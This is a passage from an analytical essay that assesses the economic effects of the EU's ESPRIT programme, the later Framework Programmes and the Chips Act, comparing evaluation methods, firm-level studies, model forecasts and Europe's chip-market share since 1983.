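ESPRIT's EUROCHIP scheme also taught chip design to more than 5,000 students, well above its target, and had about 600 of their designs manufactured.

### Attempts to measure the economic effect

In January 1984 the German parliament asked its government to report, after five years, on what ESPRIT had done for growth and employment. The government could answer only part of the question. It divided the money spent in Germany by 250,000 marks, the average yearly cost of a research job, and got about 500 jobs in the first phase and 1,200 in the second. These figures show how many people the money could pay while it lasted, and they would have been the same if every project had failed. The government thought the jobs created by more competitive firms were more important, but said nobody could quantify them.

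In 1992 the Commission had a more impressive figure from the largest companies, which estimated that about 20 percent of their recent information technology products contained technology from their ESPRIT projects. The programme had paid for only about 2 percent of their research. But a computer contains hundreds of technologies, and it would count towards the 20 percent if just one of them came from a joint project, so the figures do not show that the grants were ten times as productive as the companies' own money. The companies that supplied the estimate were also the programme's main beneficiaries.

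In 1996 the Commission paid consultants to measure the effects of ESPRIT's high-performance computing projects in sales and savings. They interviewed 43 participants and found 16 direct effects, which came from the innovations the projects were meant to produce, and 109 indirect ones, such as using the technology elsewhere in the firm. CORDIS's *Pilot evaluation of the economic effects of the HPCN domain of ESPRIT* reports no correlation between the effects and the money invested. With only 43 participants, a few lucky projects could hide a real correlation. Still, the result does not support the view that the programme failed because it was too small. Later statistical studies of Community-funded research compared participants with similar firms that received no funding, which none of ESPRIT's own reviewers did.

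### Cooperation outside the programme

There is stronger evidence that ESPRIT changed how firms behaved towards one another. In 1983 Bull, ICL and Siemens began planning a joint laboratory for advanced computing, which opened near Munich in January 1984 and employed fifty researchers. In 1987 the Italian chip maker SGS merged with Thomson's chip business, and a Thomson executive told Sandholtz that he was "absolutely certain" the merger came out of contacts made in ESPRIT. The programme's director, Jean-Marie Cadiou, counted 32 alliances between European and American firms in 1983 and six between European firms. The figures for 1986 were 49 and 46.

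Cadiou had a stake in the figures, and between 1983 and 1986 the Commission also exempted many joint research agreements from competition law and governments began to plan the single market. But the executives Sandholtz interviewed gave similar accounts. An ICL official said the benefits of cooperation mattered far more than the funding, and another executive said he could now call friends at Siemens or Philips and ask what was going on.

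The timing suggests that the meetings did more than the grants to encourage cooperation. The Twelve met in November 1982 to start a group promoting common standards for linking computers, and the three companies discussed their laboratory the following spring. Both happened before the Council had approved the main programme, when the pilot phase had only 11.5 million ECU of Community money. Talks about a research programme had brought together people who had never worked with each other. The prospect of a large subsidy may have persuaded them to take part, but they did not need 750 million ECU to keep talking.

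The group's standards had mixed success. It backed a set of international rules called Open Systems Interconnection, hoping that customers would stop buying IBM machines just to match the ones they had. The British government began to require the rules for the computers it bought, and IBM's European branch announced products that followed them. But the internet's rules, which came from American defence research, eventually became the standard instead. In 1985 six European companies formed another group to promote Unix as a common operating system, the basic software that runs a computer's programs. This group was more successful, though Unix itself came from AT&T.

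### The later phases

By early 1986 the Commission had almost used up the money for ESPRIT's first phase and wanted to start the second in 1987. Its officials put ESPRIT into a much larger proposal for the second Framework Programme, expecting that governments which wanted ESPRIT would also accept smaller programmes they cared less about. Britain, France and Germany wanted ESPRIT but objected to the total of 10,300 million ECU, and Britain held out longest. The heads of the Twelve warned that they would have to release or reassign 600 researchers. The Council adopted the second phase in April 1988, more than two years after the money for the first had begun to run out. Projects already under way continued, but the dispute over the larger budget had delayed ESPRIT by much of a chip generation.

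The second phase had twice as much money and larger projects, some of which had to combine several technologies into a working system. More than 1,000 consortia applied and 156 won contracts. The German government approved of the change but thought there were still too many projects, each too narrow. It suspected this was because the programme had to treat every member state fairly. For the third phase, the Commission chose 312 projects from 1,259 proposals in 1992. One concerned flat screens, and its partners had already set up a joint company to manufacture them. ESPRIT paid for research the company needed, but not for the factory. This was nearly the reverse of the original approach, in which the Twelve had started with research and left products for later.

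In 1992 a review board appointed by the Commission recommended ending ESPRIT. Its chairman was a former director of Philips, and its members came from large companies, including Fiat, Daimler-Benz and IBM. According to CORDIS's *Commission reply to criticism of ESPRIT, RACE and DRIVE*, the board wanted new research programmes to replace ESPRIT, RACE and the road transport programme DRIVE, though it did not dispute the value of some of the projects. In what appears to be a summary of the same review, Cadiou reported that the board had found good technological results in many projects and wanted research linked more closely to product development. Cadiou did not mention the recommendation to end ESPRIT. Martin Bangemann, a vice-president of the Commission, told a member of the European Parliament that the Commission had largely followed the board's advice in its plans for 1994 to 1998.

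The European Court of Auditors, which checks the Community's spending, was harsher. Tech Monitor reported that the auditors concluded, after about a decade of funding, that ESPRIT had failed to develop technology that would make the European electronics industry competitive. They noted that Europe made up 34 percent of the world market for integrated circuits but supplied only 9 percent. They thought many projects had started and finished with little regard for whether anyone would buy the results. Another Tech Monitor article reported that they also found the programme too slow in designing and carrying out projects, though they acknowledged "some remarkable successes".

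The auditors repeated a complaint about speed that a third of the participants had made in 1985. Their point about marketing was also correct, but the rules had contributed to the problem by calling for research five to ten years from the market. The auditors judged ESPRIT at a fairer time than Britain's auditors had judged Alvey, because the first ESPRIT projects were by then old enough to have led to sales. The chip figures are weaker evidence against the programme. They show that Europe still bought far more chips than it made, but not how large the difference would have been without ESPRIT.

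For ESPRIT's last phase, from 1994 to 1998, the Commission expanded the programme to serve users of technology as well as suppliers. CORDIS's *ESPRIT programme* describes the changes. Many projects now joined a supplier with a customer, and the programme also paid for "take-up measures", which helped firms throughout industry adopt new technology. The Commission updated the work plan every year, issued calls more often, and in some areas read a short first proposal before asking for a full one. These changes addressed the complaints about delay and cost, as well as the slow use of technology, where Europe had lagged further in the early 1980s than it had in production. But they disadvantaged researchers, and ERCIM's *Long Term Research in ESPRIT* records a common feeling among scientists that even the part of the programme reserved for long-term research was becoming short-term.

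### Did cooperation replace competitiveness as the goal?

Arnold and Guy, who both worked on the evaluation of Alvey, accused the Commission of changing ESPRIT's chief goal from technological advance to collaboration for its own sake. Sandholtz thought this was only partly true. He agreed that the Commission had come to emphasise cooperation more, but argued that it was far too soon for anyone to detect a narrower technology gap, so officials pointed to the success they could show. He also found that official documents listed cooperation first in some places and technology first in others.

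In the 1980s, officials could reasonably leave competitiveness out of their assessments of ESPRIT because it was too early to measure. They did not go back and assess it once enough time had passed. In 1992 Michel Carpentier, the head of the responsible department, still described the purpose as strengthening European companies in world markets, but he claimed only that ESPRIT had been "highly successful in promoting industrial cooperation". In its report for 1993 and 1994, as summarised by CORDIS, the Commission gave the primary objective as reinforcing cooperation and strengthening the technological base, and judged that ESPRIT had broadly achieved it. It listed competitiveness as an aim of the next programme.

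Arnold and Guy were therefore right about the direction of the change, though they overstated how new it was. Cooperation had been one of ESPRIT's three official objectives from the beginning, but in 1983 the Commission presented joint research as a way to save an industry that might otherwise disappear. Ten years later it presented the joint research itself as the achievement. Van Walsum-Stachowicz found that by the early 1990s governments no longer thought that public money for the Twelve, several of which were in crisis, gave them "value for money", particularly in jobs.

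In 1992, when prices were collapsing and even IBM had just made a loss, Cadiou admitted that European companies had suffered most. "R&D alone is not enough," he wrote, because European firms also faced worse financial conditions, commercial practices and access to markets than their American and Japanese rivals. If he was right, the projects could have gone as planned and the industry would still have lost ground.

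## Did Framework Programme money change what firms and researchers did?

Framework Programme money helped researchers in several fields work together across Europe, and grants to small independent firms made them grow. It is much less certain that joint research made firms more competitive, which was its original purpose. The Commission's figures for the return to the whole economy, up to €11 for every euro, are model forecasts that depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions.

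### An example with numbers

Suppose a programme pays half the cost of a €2 million project at each of 100 firms. The firms do €200 million of research, of which €100 million is publicly funded. Without the programme, 25 of the firms would have done no project, 60 would have run a smaller one costing €1.2 million, and 15 would have paid the full €2 million themselves. Total research would then have been €102 million, so the €100 million in grants added €98 million of research. The firms' own spending hardly changed, at €100 million with the programme and €102 million without it.

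A survey could accurately report that 85 percent of these firms needed the grant to run the project as planned, or that 75 percent would have done some of the work anyway. A minister could not tell from either figure that the programme had added roughly what it cost.

Suppose each funded firm's yearly sales grow from €10 million to €13 million over the next five years, while similar firms without a grant grow from €10 million to €12 million. The estimated effect is €1 million per funded firm, a third of its growth. If €600,000 of that came from European rivals, Europe gained only €400,000 per funded firm. If instead other European firms learned from the research and sold more, Europe gained more than €1 million per funded firm.

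*Assessing the Socio-economic Impacts of the Framework Programme* (Georghiou, Rigby and colleagues, 2002) uses "input additionality" for the extra research spending that a grant brings about and "output additionality" for the extra results. It also covers behavioural additionality, which is a change in how a firm works that may outlast the grant, and gains in the skills of the firm's staff.

### How evaluators estimate the effect

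ESPRIT's reviewers relied mainly on surveys of participants. Such surveys are cheap and can reveal changes in behaviour that do not appear in company accounts, but the respondents have an interest in the programme. Georghiou and colleagues reviewed 28 evaluations of Framework research and found that evaluators often failed to check answers against company records, neglected firms that had not taken part, and gave more attention to short-term results than to long-term ones.

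A second method is to interview managers and add up the gains they report. Economists at BETA, a research institute in Strasbourg that developed the best-known version, ask managers to estimate the sales and savings that followed from a project and how much of each was due to it. The 1996 study of ESPRIT's high-performance computing projects used much the same approach. Interviewers can find benefits in parts of a firm that a statistician would not look at, but they have only the manager's guess about what would have happened without the project.

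Statisticians can instead compare funded firms with unfunded ones of similar size, age, sector and past growth. They usually measure how much each group changed after the grant date, which removes permanent differences between the groups. This accounts for everything the database records, but not for the quality of a firm's ideas or managers, which may be why the firm won the grant.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line largely solves that problem. If experts rank 50 proposals and the money runs out after the tenth, the tenth and eleventh firms are probably much alike, and the eleventh missed out because of the size of the budget. But the result applies only to firms near the line, and researchers need the confidential list of rejected applicants to calculate it.

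None of these methods captures all of the programme's effects outside the funded firms. To estimate those, the Commission uses macroeconomic models that simulate the whole economy with and without the programme.

### The large electronics firms

Large firms are the hardest to study with any of these methods, because they spend so much on research that a grant makes little difference to the total. Giarratana and Torrisi (2000), in *Competence accumulation and collaborative ventures*, studied the fifteen largest European electronics firms, most of them members of the Twelve. They collected 2,240 research agreements the firms had signed since 1984 with EU sponsorship, through ESPRIT, EUREKA and other programmes, and 1,970 private agreements, such as joint ventures and licences, reported in trade journals. They tested whether firms with more agreements in one year had larger shares of the world's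 patent applications in the next, controlling for sales, research spending and earlier patents.

The sponsored agreements had no significant effect. Private agreements had a significant effect only outside a firm's main business, so the study does not show that private cooperation generally works and public cooperation doesn't.

A second test separated private agreements by the partners' nationality. Only those with a partner from outside Europe, and outside the firm's main business, had a significant effect. Giarratana and Torrisi think this is because firms learn most from partners with different strengths. In 1995, for example, the Swedish telephone-equipment maker Ericsson agreed to build the American firm Tandem's computers into its future products. The sponsored agreements involved more than 5,000 partners, but only seven were American and one was Japanese. If the explanation is right,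 the weakness was in the programmes' design, which brought together European firms with the same gaps.

The study is strong evidence against the original claim that sponsored cooperation would restore Europe's electronics champions, but weaker evidence that the research was worthless. The test measured patenting one year later, which is early for precompetitive research. Software was the largest field for sponsored agreements, and software projects mostly produce programs and standards that firms do not patent. The funding was also small. ESPRIT's total for 1984 to 1994 was about as large as Siemens's research spending in 1990 alone. A firm whose technology is already improving may also find it easier to attract an American partner, in which case the partner did not cause the improvement.

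### Joint research in other industries

Studies of a wider range of firms give mixed results. Benfratello and Sembenelli (2002), in *Research Joint Ventures and firm level performance*, compared firms in EUREKA projects with firms in consortia under the third and fourth Framework Programmes. Participation in EUREKA was associated with higher labour productivity and a wider margin between prices and costs, while firms in the Framework Programmes showed no clear pattern.

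EUREKA consortia choose their own subjects, while Framework consortia have to fit the Commission's work programme. Marin and Siotis, in *Public Policies Towards Research Joint Venture Formation*, studied how firms form consortia under both schemes and found that the Framework ones fitted a "top-down" design. Letting firms choose may therefore produce more useful research, but it may also attract firms that already have a promising product in mind and would have done well without EUREKA.

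Aguiar and Gagnepain (2017), in *European Cooperative R&D and Firm Performance*, reached a more favourable result for the fifth Framework Programme, which ran from 1998 to 2002. The programme divided its money among "key actions", broad topics chosen for their social and economic importance. A firm working on a generously funded topic therefore had a better chance of a grant, even if its technology was no more promising than other firms'. Aguiar and Gagnepain used these differences in funding to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the firms, and found a significant effect on competitiveness. The method fails if the favoured topics also received other help, such as national subsidies or new regulations that created customers.

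In *The Impact of EU Grants for Research and Innovation on Firms' Performance*, Kátay, Mosberger and Tucci analysed applicants to the seventh programme from 46 countries. Grants raised firms' sales and labour productivity by about 18 percent but had no significant effect on employment. The researchers suspect that other barriers kept the firms from expanding.

The largest study of Horizon 2020, by Mitra and Niakaros, two officials in the Commission's research department, covered about 40,000 companies. It compared winners with unsuccessful applicants whose proposals had also scored well. Winners gained about 20 percent in employment and about 30 percent in revenues and assets.

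These averages combine very different results across industries. According to SwissCore's *The financial firm-level effect of Horizon 2020*, the gains were greatest in professional, scientific and technical services, where revenues rose by about 40 percent. In information and communication firms, only assets grew. Mitra and Niakaros found no effect in manufacturing, the sector that the first programmes were meant to save.

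Sources also disagree about how long the gains lasted. SwissCore reports that the effects in professional services were still present after two and a half years, but that was the average length of a project, so many of these firms may still have been receiving money. Fuest, Gros and colleagues (2025), in *Funding Ideas, Not Companies*, interpret the same study as evidence of a temporary effect, and their own results are consistent with this.

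### What happened after the grants ended

Fuest and colleagues matched the Commission's public list of grants since 2014 to company accounts. They analysed 11,877 firms that had taken part in only one project, to avoid mixing up the effects of several grants. In the first years of a grant, revenue was about 10 percent higher than in the year before the grant began. By the third year, roughly when the average project ended, the gain had disappeared.

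Even the temporary gain may partly reflect accounting, because some firms record the grant itself as income. The average collaborative grant in the sample equalled 36 percent of a firm's yearly revenue and lasted almost four years, so recording it as income could alone produce a rise of about this size, at least in small firms.

Consortia above and below the median of 17 members had much the same results, although the researchers had expected large ones to do worse because coordinating twenty partners is expensive. They therefore blame the detailed instructions in the Commission's calls. One 2025 call for cheaper batteries was open only to lithium-ion and sodium-ion designs, and manufacturers were expected to use one of four existing production processes. Manufacturers are probably working on such problems already, so the grants likely pay for research they would have done anyway.

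This explanation fits the comparison of EUREKA with the Framework Programmes, but Fuest and colleagues did not test it directly. They also had no list of rejected consortia, and they accept that declining firms may have turned to Horizon as a last resort. For these reasons they do not claim to prove that collaborative grants fail. But among firms with a single project, they found no sign of the lasting growth that the programme's backers promised.

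### Grants to single small firms

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from the SME Instrument, a part of Horizon 2020 that worked quite differently from ESPRIT. It spent about €3 billion on small and medium-sized firms, which could apply alone. It paid 70 percent of the cost of a project, usually between €0.5 million and €2.5 million, for one to two years, and firms had to end up with something ready to sell.

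Four independent experts scored each proposal out of 15. The agency funded the highest-scoring proposals with at least 12 points until each competition's budget ran out. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) uses confidential rankings from 176 competitions between 2014 and 2017 to compare firms on either side of the funding cutoff.

Grant winners produced 15 to 31 percent more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Their chance of attracting private investors more than doubled, and they grew faster and were less likely to fail. The effects were larger for younger and smaller firms, in industries that depend heavily on outside finance, and in poorer regions. The results suggest that the grants helped firms that could not raise money elsewhere, a problem that large electronics companies seldom had in the 1980s.

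A grant might also help a firm by showing investors that experts rated it highly. The SME Instrument made it possible to test this because firms that qualified for a grant but missed out when the budget was too small received a certificate called the Seal of Excellence. Santoleri and colleagues found that firms with only the certificate did no better than other unsuccessful applicants, so the benefit of a grant came from the money.

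The scheme also had a separate €50,000 grant for testing whether an idea was feasible, and estimates of its effect depend on the method used. Levratto and Quignon (2021), in *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, compared recipients with similar firms that had no grant and found a significant effect. Santoleri and colleagues used the rankings and found none. The result from the rankings is more reliable, since a firm good enough to win the grant probably differed from the firms it was compared with in ways that no database records.

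Fuest and colleagues followed SME grant winners for longer and compared them with firms that had the certificate. Revenue jumped by about 50 percent and then fell somewhat, but it was still significantly higher three years after the project had ended. The initial jump probably includes the grant, which averaged 70 percent of a firm's yearly revenue, but the later gain cannot include it because the payments had stopped by then.

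The lasting effect appeared only in independent firms. Small firms that belonged to larger groups received 40 percent of the money under these schemes but gained nothing measurable. As in Mitra and Niakaros's study, most of the gain was in professional and scientific services. Fuest and colleagues find this worrying, partly because ten of the fifty largest recipients in that sector are consultancies that specialise in winning EU grants. But the sector also includes companies whose business is research, so the result does not mean that the money mainly helped consultants.

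Their most quoted conclusion goes further than their evidence. They calculate that independent firms in the SME schemes received 7.5 percent of the €19.6 billion in their database, and conclude that less than 8 percent of the budget is "allocated effectively". But the single-project firms they tested had received about €4 billion, and they did not estimate results for the firms with several projects, which received most of the rest.

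### Science and networks

Revenue is a poor measure of university research, and private companies receive only about 30 percent of the Framework budget. Research results may also take decades to appear, while evaluators usually report in time for the next programme, when many projects have only just finished.

In *Understanding the Long Term Impact of the Framework Programme* (2011), a study for the Commission, Arnold, Mahieu and colleagues followed six fields across several programmes to look for slower effects. They concluded that the programme's most important contribution was getting researchers and firms to organise themselves, although Arnold had earlier criticised ESPRIT for pursuing collaboration for its own sake.

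The effect was clearest where a field was new or Europe was weak. In quantum computing, Framework money arrived as the field was emerging, helped researchers agree on an agenda, and left Europe fully competitive by 2011. In ozone research, European scientists moved from far behind the Americans to the frontier. The programme paid for multinational measurement campaigns whose results helped shape the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals. In brain research, which was already well established, the money mainly helped Europe keep up while the United States spent far more.

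The team credited Framework research, along with demonstration projects and renewable energy policies, with helping to create a significant European solar supply industry. Four months after the team reported, the German company Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency under pressure from cheaper Chinese producers. Europe lost most of its solar manufacturing but kept the research skills, much as it had in parts of electronics.

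The case studies show plausible ways that grants could have led to results, but they cannot show what would have happened without the grants. Almost every strong research organisation in Europe took part in the programme, so there was hardly anyone to compare participants with. Participants were well represented in the most cited 1 percent of papers, but a programme that selects the best applicants would produce that result even if its money changed nothing. The team also chose its fields partly from interviews with Commission officials, who were more likely to suggest successes than failures. The ozone case is the most convincing, because research campaigns across many countries need common planning and no single firm or laboratory had a reason to pay for them.

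The evidence on networks is mixed too. Arnold and colleagues found that organisations began working with foreign partners when they joined their first project and continued to do so in later programmes. European organisations also became more central in the worldwide network of scientists who publish together. But the same organisations kept winning funding, and continued cooperation inside a subsidised programme does not prove a lasting habit. Giarratana and Torrisi report that unsubsidised agreements between European firms declined in the 1990s, while agreements with American firms increased. The rise in European alliances that ESPRIT's director had celebrated in the 1980s therefore did not continue without subsidy.

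### The return to the whole economy

Official evaluations estimate a far larger total benefit than any study of firms could. According to EOC's *Horizon 2020 evaluation shows that investment in EU research and innovation*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement, the final evaluation of Horizon 2020 estimated that the programme would add an average of €15.9 billion a year to the EU's GDP, or €429 billion between 2014 and 2040. The total is more than five times the programme's cost.

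The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) used three models for the current programme. The yearly gains in the table are in billions of euros at 2020 prices.

| Model | Grants included | Gain in 2023 | Gain in 2034 | Gain in 2045 | Total gain per euro by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEMESIS | Signed by June 2023 | 3.3 | 13.8 | 6.6 | Up to €11 |
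| RHOMOLO | Signed by July 2024 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 4.8 | More than €6.50 |
| FIDELIO | Signed by July 2024 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | €4.40 |

In these models, spending on research first creates work for researchers and their suppliers. It then adds to a stock of knowledge, which raises productivity in the funded industries and in others that learn from them, until the knowledge becomes outdated. The modellers take the size of each effect from earlier research or choose it themselves. They can therefore calculate what would follow if Framework research raised productivity by a given amount, but they cannot use the models to test whether it did.

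The Commission's own results depend heavily on the assumptions. The highest return in the table is two and a half times the lowest. An earlier version of RHOMOLO, which the Commission used to assess Horizon Europe before the programme began, predicted a cumulative gain of 0.63 percent of GDP by 2030. The new version predicts 0.73 percent from about half as much money, so the estimated return per euro has more than doubled. The Commission attributes this to new assumptions about where the money goes, how much private investment it attracts, and what additional returns European funds earn. Whether European money achieves more than national money is one of the main questions an evaluation should answer, but the modellers had to assume the answer.

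In its annex on methods, the European Commission warns readers not to treat the results as an exact measure of the programme's impact. It was less careful in its publicity, *Horizon Europe Delivers Up to €11 in Economic Gains* (2025), which put the highest of the three figures in its headline and used the present tense for gains that the model spreads over the years to 2045.

The Commission also calculated that every euro of cost brings society five to six euros of benefit. It included what applicants spend on their proposals, which nobody had counted for ESPRIT. A consortium's coordinator typically needs 36 to 45 working days to prepare a proposal, and each partner needs 16 to 25. The Commission estimates that applicants have spent between €1.9 billion and €2.8 billion on proposals so far, or 3 to 5 percent of the money awarded. Of the applicants, 44 percent thought the effort was out of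 proportion to their chances.

The benefit is the weaker part of the calculation. The Commission used the forecast gain in GDP, but the ratio leaves out the cost of the extra labour and capital needed to produce it. In the RHOMOLO model, the programme raises employment by up to 128,000, and the new workers' wages count in full as a benefit, even though some of them would otherwise have been doing something else of value.

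The models rest on a sound idea, that research can bring society a higher return than it brings the firm that paid for it, because others learn from the results. Georghiou and colleagues cite many studies that found this. Santoleri and colleagues found a small example in the SME Instrument, where more new firms in the same technology appeared near a firm after it won a grant. But collaborative projects take most of the Framework budget, and the firms in them seem to gain little once the grant ends. If the returns the Commission reports on those projects are real, most of the benefit must go to people and companies outside the consortia, and none of these studies has measured it there.

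## Did the gap close after 1984, and what explains the result?

The gap did not close. European firms had about 12 percent of world chip sales in 1983 and about 10 percent in 2023. Nearly all of Europe's large computer makers have left the business, and its lead in telecommunications equipment has shrunk. The programmes were too small relative to these industries for market shares alone to show whether they helped. Europe succeeded in mobile telephony, chipmaking machines and airliners, but research grants had little to do with two of those three successes.

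### How the forecasts turned out

The table scores the forecasts and targets that the programmes' backers and some outside observers published in the early and mid-1980s.

| Forecast or target | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Davignon, 1980: Europe's share of chip production to rise from 6 to 12 percent by 1985 | The share was 5.9 percent in 1982, and output was growing faster in America and Japan | Almost certainly missed |
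| French law, 1982: research spending to reach 2.5 percent of national product by 1985 | About 2.2 percent in 1985, and still below 2.5 percent in the 2020s | Missed |
| French electronics plan, 1982: 9 percent growth, 50,000 new jobs and a trade surplus | The state almost certainly spent less than it had promised | No fair test |
| The same plan: independence in chip technology by 1986 | Thomson merged its chip business with Italy's SGS in 1987 | Missed |
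| The Twelve: most of the industry could disappear within a few years without a joint programme | The Council approved the programme, and eight of the twelve firms were still independent at the end of 1990 | Wrong about the timing, untestable about the cause |
| *The Economist*: Europe's trade deficit in information technology to grow from $9 billion (1983) to $26 billion (1994) | The deficit grew, and in chips alone it was almost €20 billion in 2021 | Right about the direction |
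| The Commission, 1986: Europe's share of the world market to fall from 23 percent (1980) to 21 percent (1990) | European firms' share of chip sales fell from about 12 percent in 1983 to almost 11 percent in 1990 | Plausible |

Davignon and the French government promised to change the trend and failed, and forecasts that extended it were more accurate. The Commission predicted a loss of two points out of 23, or about a tenth, and European chip makers lost about a tenth of their share between 1983 and 1990. Chips were only one part of the industry, so the match makes the forecast plausible but does not confirm it.

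Something close to the disaster that the Twelve predicted happened to Europe's computer industry, but it took decades, and ESPRIT was running for more than half of that time. AEG, Plessey, Nixdorf and ICL had all lost their independence by the end of 1990. Olivetti gave up personal computers in 1997. Siemens moved its computers into a joint venture with Fujitsu in 1999 and sold its half ten years later, and Bull shrank until the French services company Atos bought it in 2014. Either the danger was as great as the firms said and the programme did not avert it, or the firms exaggerated.

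### Chips, computers and telecommunications since 1983

No single measure of Europe's chip share covers the full forty years. Older figures cover the sales of Western European firms. The newest, from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for a proposed second Chips Act, cover firms based in the EU. The Commission also publishes a wider share that includes design software, materials and chip-making machines, and a narrower one for factory capacity in the EU, whoever owns it.

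| Year | European firms' share of chip sales | Share including machines, materials and design software | Share of world production or capacity located in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | about 12% | – | – |
| 1988 | 10% | – | – |
| 1990 | almost 11% | – | – |
| 2013 | – | – | about 10% |
| 2020 | – | 9.3% | about 9% |
| 2021 | – | 8.9% | – |
| 2022 | – | 9.8% | – |
| 2023 | 10.1% | 11.7% | – |
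| 2030 (forecast) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 8.1% |

European chip makers lost market share steeply in the five years before the programmes, and their share has drifted slightly downwards since. The market grew from roughly $18 billion in 1983 to more than $500 billion in 2023, so they now sell about 25 times as much as they did then, before adjusting for inflation. They have roughly kept up with the industry's growth but have not caught up with its leaders.

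The wider share rose to 11.7 percent in 2023, at least partly because sales of memory chips, which European firms hardly make, slumped that year. Now a boom in AI hardware, which European firms do not supply, is lowering the share. According to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), the industry expects world chip sales to almost double in 2026, to $1.51 trillion, largely because of demand for this hardware. The Commission's forecast of 9.6 percent in 2030 may therefore prove too high.

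Europe still buys far more chips than it makes. In 2021 its trade deficit in chips was €19.5 billion, and according to the European Commission's evaluation of the first Chips Act, the EU accounted for 20 percent of the world's end users by market value, while its companies had 9 percent of production. That 20 percent is slightly more than the EU's share of the world economy. In 1984 Europe lagged furthest behind in using chips, and that lag seems largely to have gone, although the old and new figures count consumption differently.

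The loss was much greater in computers. *Science-Technology-Industry Links and the "European Paradox"* (Dosi, Llerena and Sylos Labini, 2005) cites an OECD ranking of the largest information technology firms. No European company was among the top ten makers of computer equipment, and only one was among the top ten in software. Europe looks much stronger in trade figures from the same years. France, Germany, Italy and Britain together had 26 percent of world exports of computers and office machines in 1996 and 22 percent in 2002, about the same share as the United States in each year. But the European total includes trade between European countries, and many of the factories belonged to American and Asian companies. Foreign companies had also owned much of Europe's computer industry in 1982.

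Europe did better for longer in telecommunications, and its firms led the world in mobile networks and telephones in the 1990s. Dosi and colleagues report that the EU had lost its lead in producing telecommunications equipment by the early 2000s, although it still had three of the ten largest makers. Two of today's main suppliers of mobile networks, Ericsson and Nokia, are European. Nokia was also once the largest maker of mobile phones, but it lost that market after Apple and Google changed what phones could do, and it sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

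Japan, the rival Europe had feared, did worse than Europe. Japanese companies accounted for about half of the chip industry's investment in 1990 and for 4 percent or less in 2022, according to figures reproduced in the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). Japan's share of world electronics exports fell from 25 to 18 percent between 1996 and 2002, while the share of the four large European countries rose slightly. Europe would look successful if compared only with Japan, but the leading places went to American firms and to newcomers in South Korea, Taiwan and China, which the European plans of the early 1980s had largely ignored.

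### Another attempt at doubling

Davignon's 1980 target was the first of three attempts to double European chip production. In 2013 the Commission adopted a strategy to bring Europe's share of chip production closer to its share of the world economy, which meant doubling the value of its output by some time between 2020 and 2025. European capacity grew by 63 percent between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster, so Europe's share fell.

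In 2021 the Commission set a new target for the EU to make 20 percent, by value, of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips by 2030. Shortages during the pandemic then made the target more urgent, as a lack of chips had cut German car production to its 1975 level. The Commission proposed the Chips Act in February 2022, and it came into force in September 2023. The Act supports shared research facilities, sets out when governments may subsidise kinds of factory that Europe does not yet have, and creates a system for monitoring shortages.

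The target confused two measures, as Davignon's had. The Commission called it a doubling from 10 percent, but the European Court of Auditors found that this figure was EU-based companies' share of revenue across the whole chip industry, including machines and materials. The target was for advanced chips made in the EU, and the Commission defined the most advanced as those below 5 nanometres, a label for how finely a factory can work. In 2020 only two companies, one in Taiwan and one in South Korea, made chips even at 5 nanometres, and no factory in the EU could go below 22, so Europe's true starting point was zero.

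The auditors, who are independent of the Commission, concluded in April 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach the target. The market was growing so quickly that a 20 percent share would have required about four times the existing capacity. The Commission forecast a share of 11.7 percent for 2030, even on the wider measure. Annemie Turtelboom, who led the audit, called the target "essentially aspirational" (van Gerven 2025, *EU Chips Act "needs a reality check," say auditors*).

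The size of the investment explains much of this verdict. The Commission announced at least €43 billion of public and policy-driven investment, and hoped that companies would match it. It directly manages only about €4.5 billion of the resulting €86 billion, so member states and firms make most of the decisions. The world's top chip makers had budgeted about €405 billion for 2020 to 2023 alone. ASML, a Dutch company that sells lithography machines to chip factories, estimated in 2022 that Europe would need about €63 billion of investment just to keep an 8 percent share, and about €251 billion to reach 20 percent. ASML would gain from a larger programme, but the auditors' comparison supports the same conclusion.

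European customers were also not short of advanced chips. Companies the Commission surveyed in 2022 mostly expected to need chips of 65 to 90 nanometres, an old, cheap type that cars and industrial machines use in large numbers. The auditors could not tell whether the Act served this demand well enough, because the Commission had skipped the usual impact assessment. The Commission had not fully evaluated the 2013 strategy either, so it began the third attempt at doubling without being able to explain why the second had failed.

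By June 2026 the Act had generated €52 billion of investment and 16,000 direct jobs, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*, or more than €3 million for each direct job. Intel had cancelled the most advanced factory planned for the EU, at Magdeburg, although the German government had offered it about €10 billion. The Commission has proposed a replacement for the Act. European Parliament Research says the new version should correct a policy that concentrated too much on giant factories and too little on chip design, packaging, materials and customers.

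### What a missed target proves

A missed target shows that a prediction was wrong, but whether the policy failed depends on what would have happened without it. In its forecast for the Chips Act, for example, the Commission expects EU capacity to rise by 30 percent by 2030, from 1.07 million to 1.39 million wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes chips). It expects the EU's share of world capacity to stay at 8.1 percent, because the rest of the world is expanding as well. Together, these figures imply a world total of about 17.2 million wafers a month in 2030.

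Neither Europe's published share of 8.1 percent nor its distance from the 20 percent target shows how much the Act added. If companies build all of the extra European capacity because of the Act, and would not otherwise have built those factories anywhere, the EU's share without the Act would have been 6.4 percent, or 1.07 million wafers out of 16.8 million. The Act would then have added almost two points, which is a large effect for an industrial policy. If companies would have built the same factories without subsidies, the Act would have added nothing.

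The European Court of Auditors saw a particular risk of deadweight, meaning aid for work that firms would have done anyway, in the rule that lets companies start work before the Commission has approved their aid. The rule speeds up projects but favours firms that were ready to go ahead without aid. The auditors also found that 14 large recipients planned to spend about €2.65 of their own money for every euro of public money in 2014 to 2020, compared with about €1.50 so far in the current period. The drop could mean that governments are paying for work the firms would have done anyway, or that they are now funding riskier projects that need more help.

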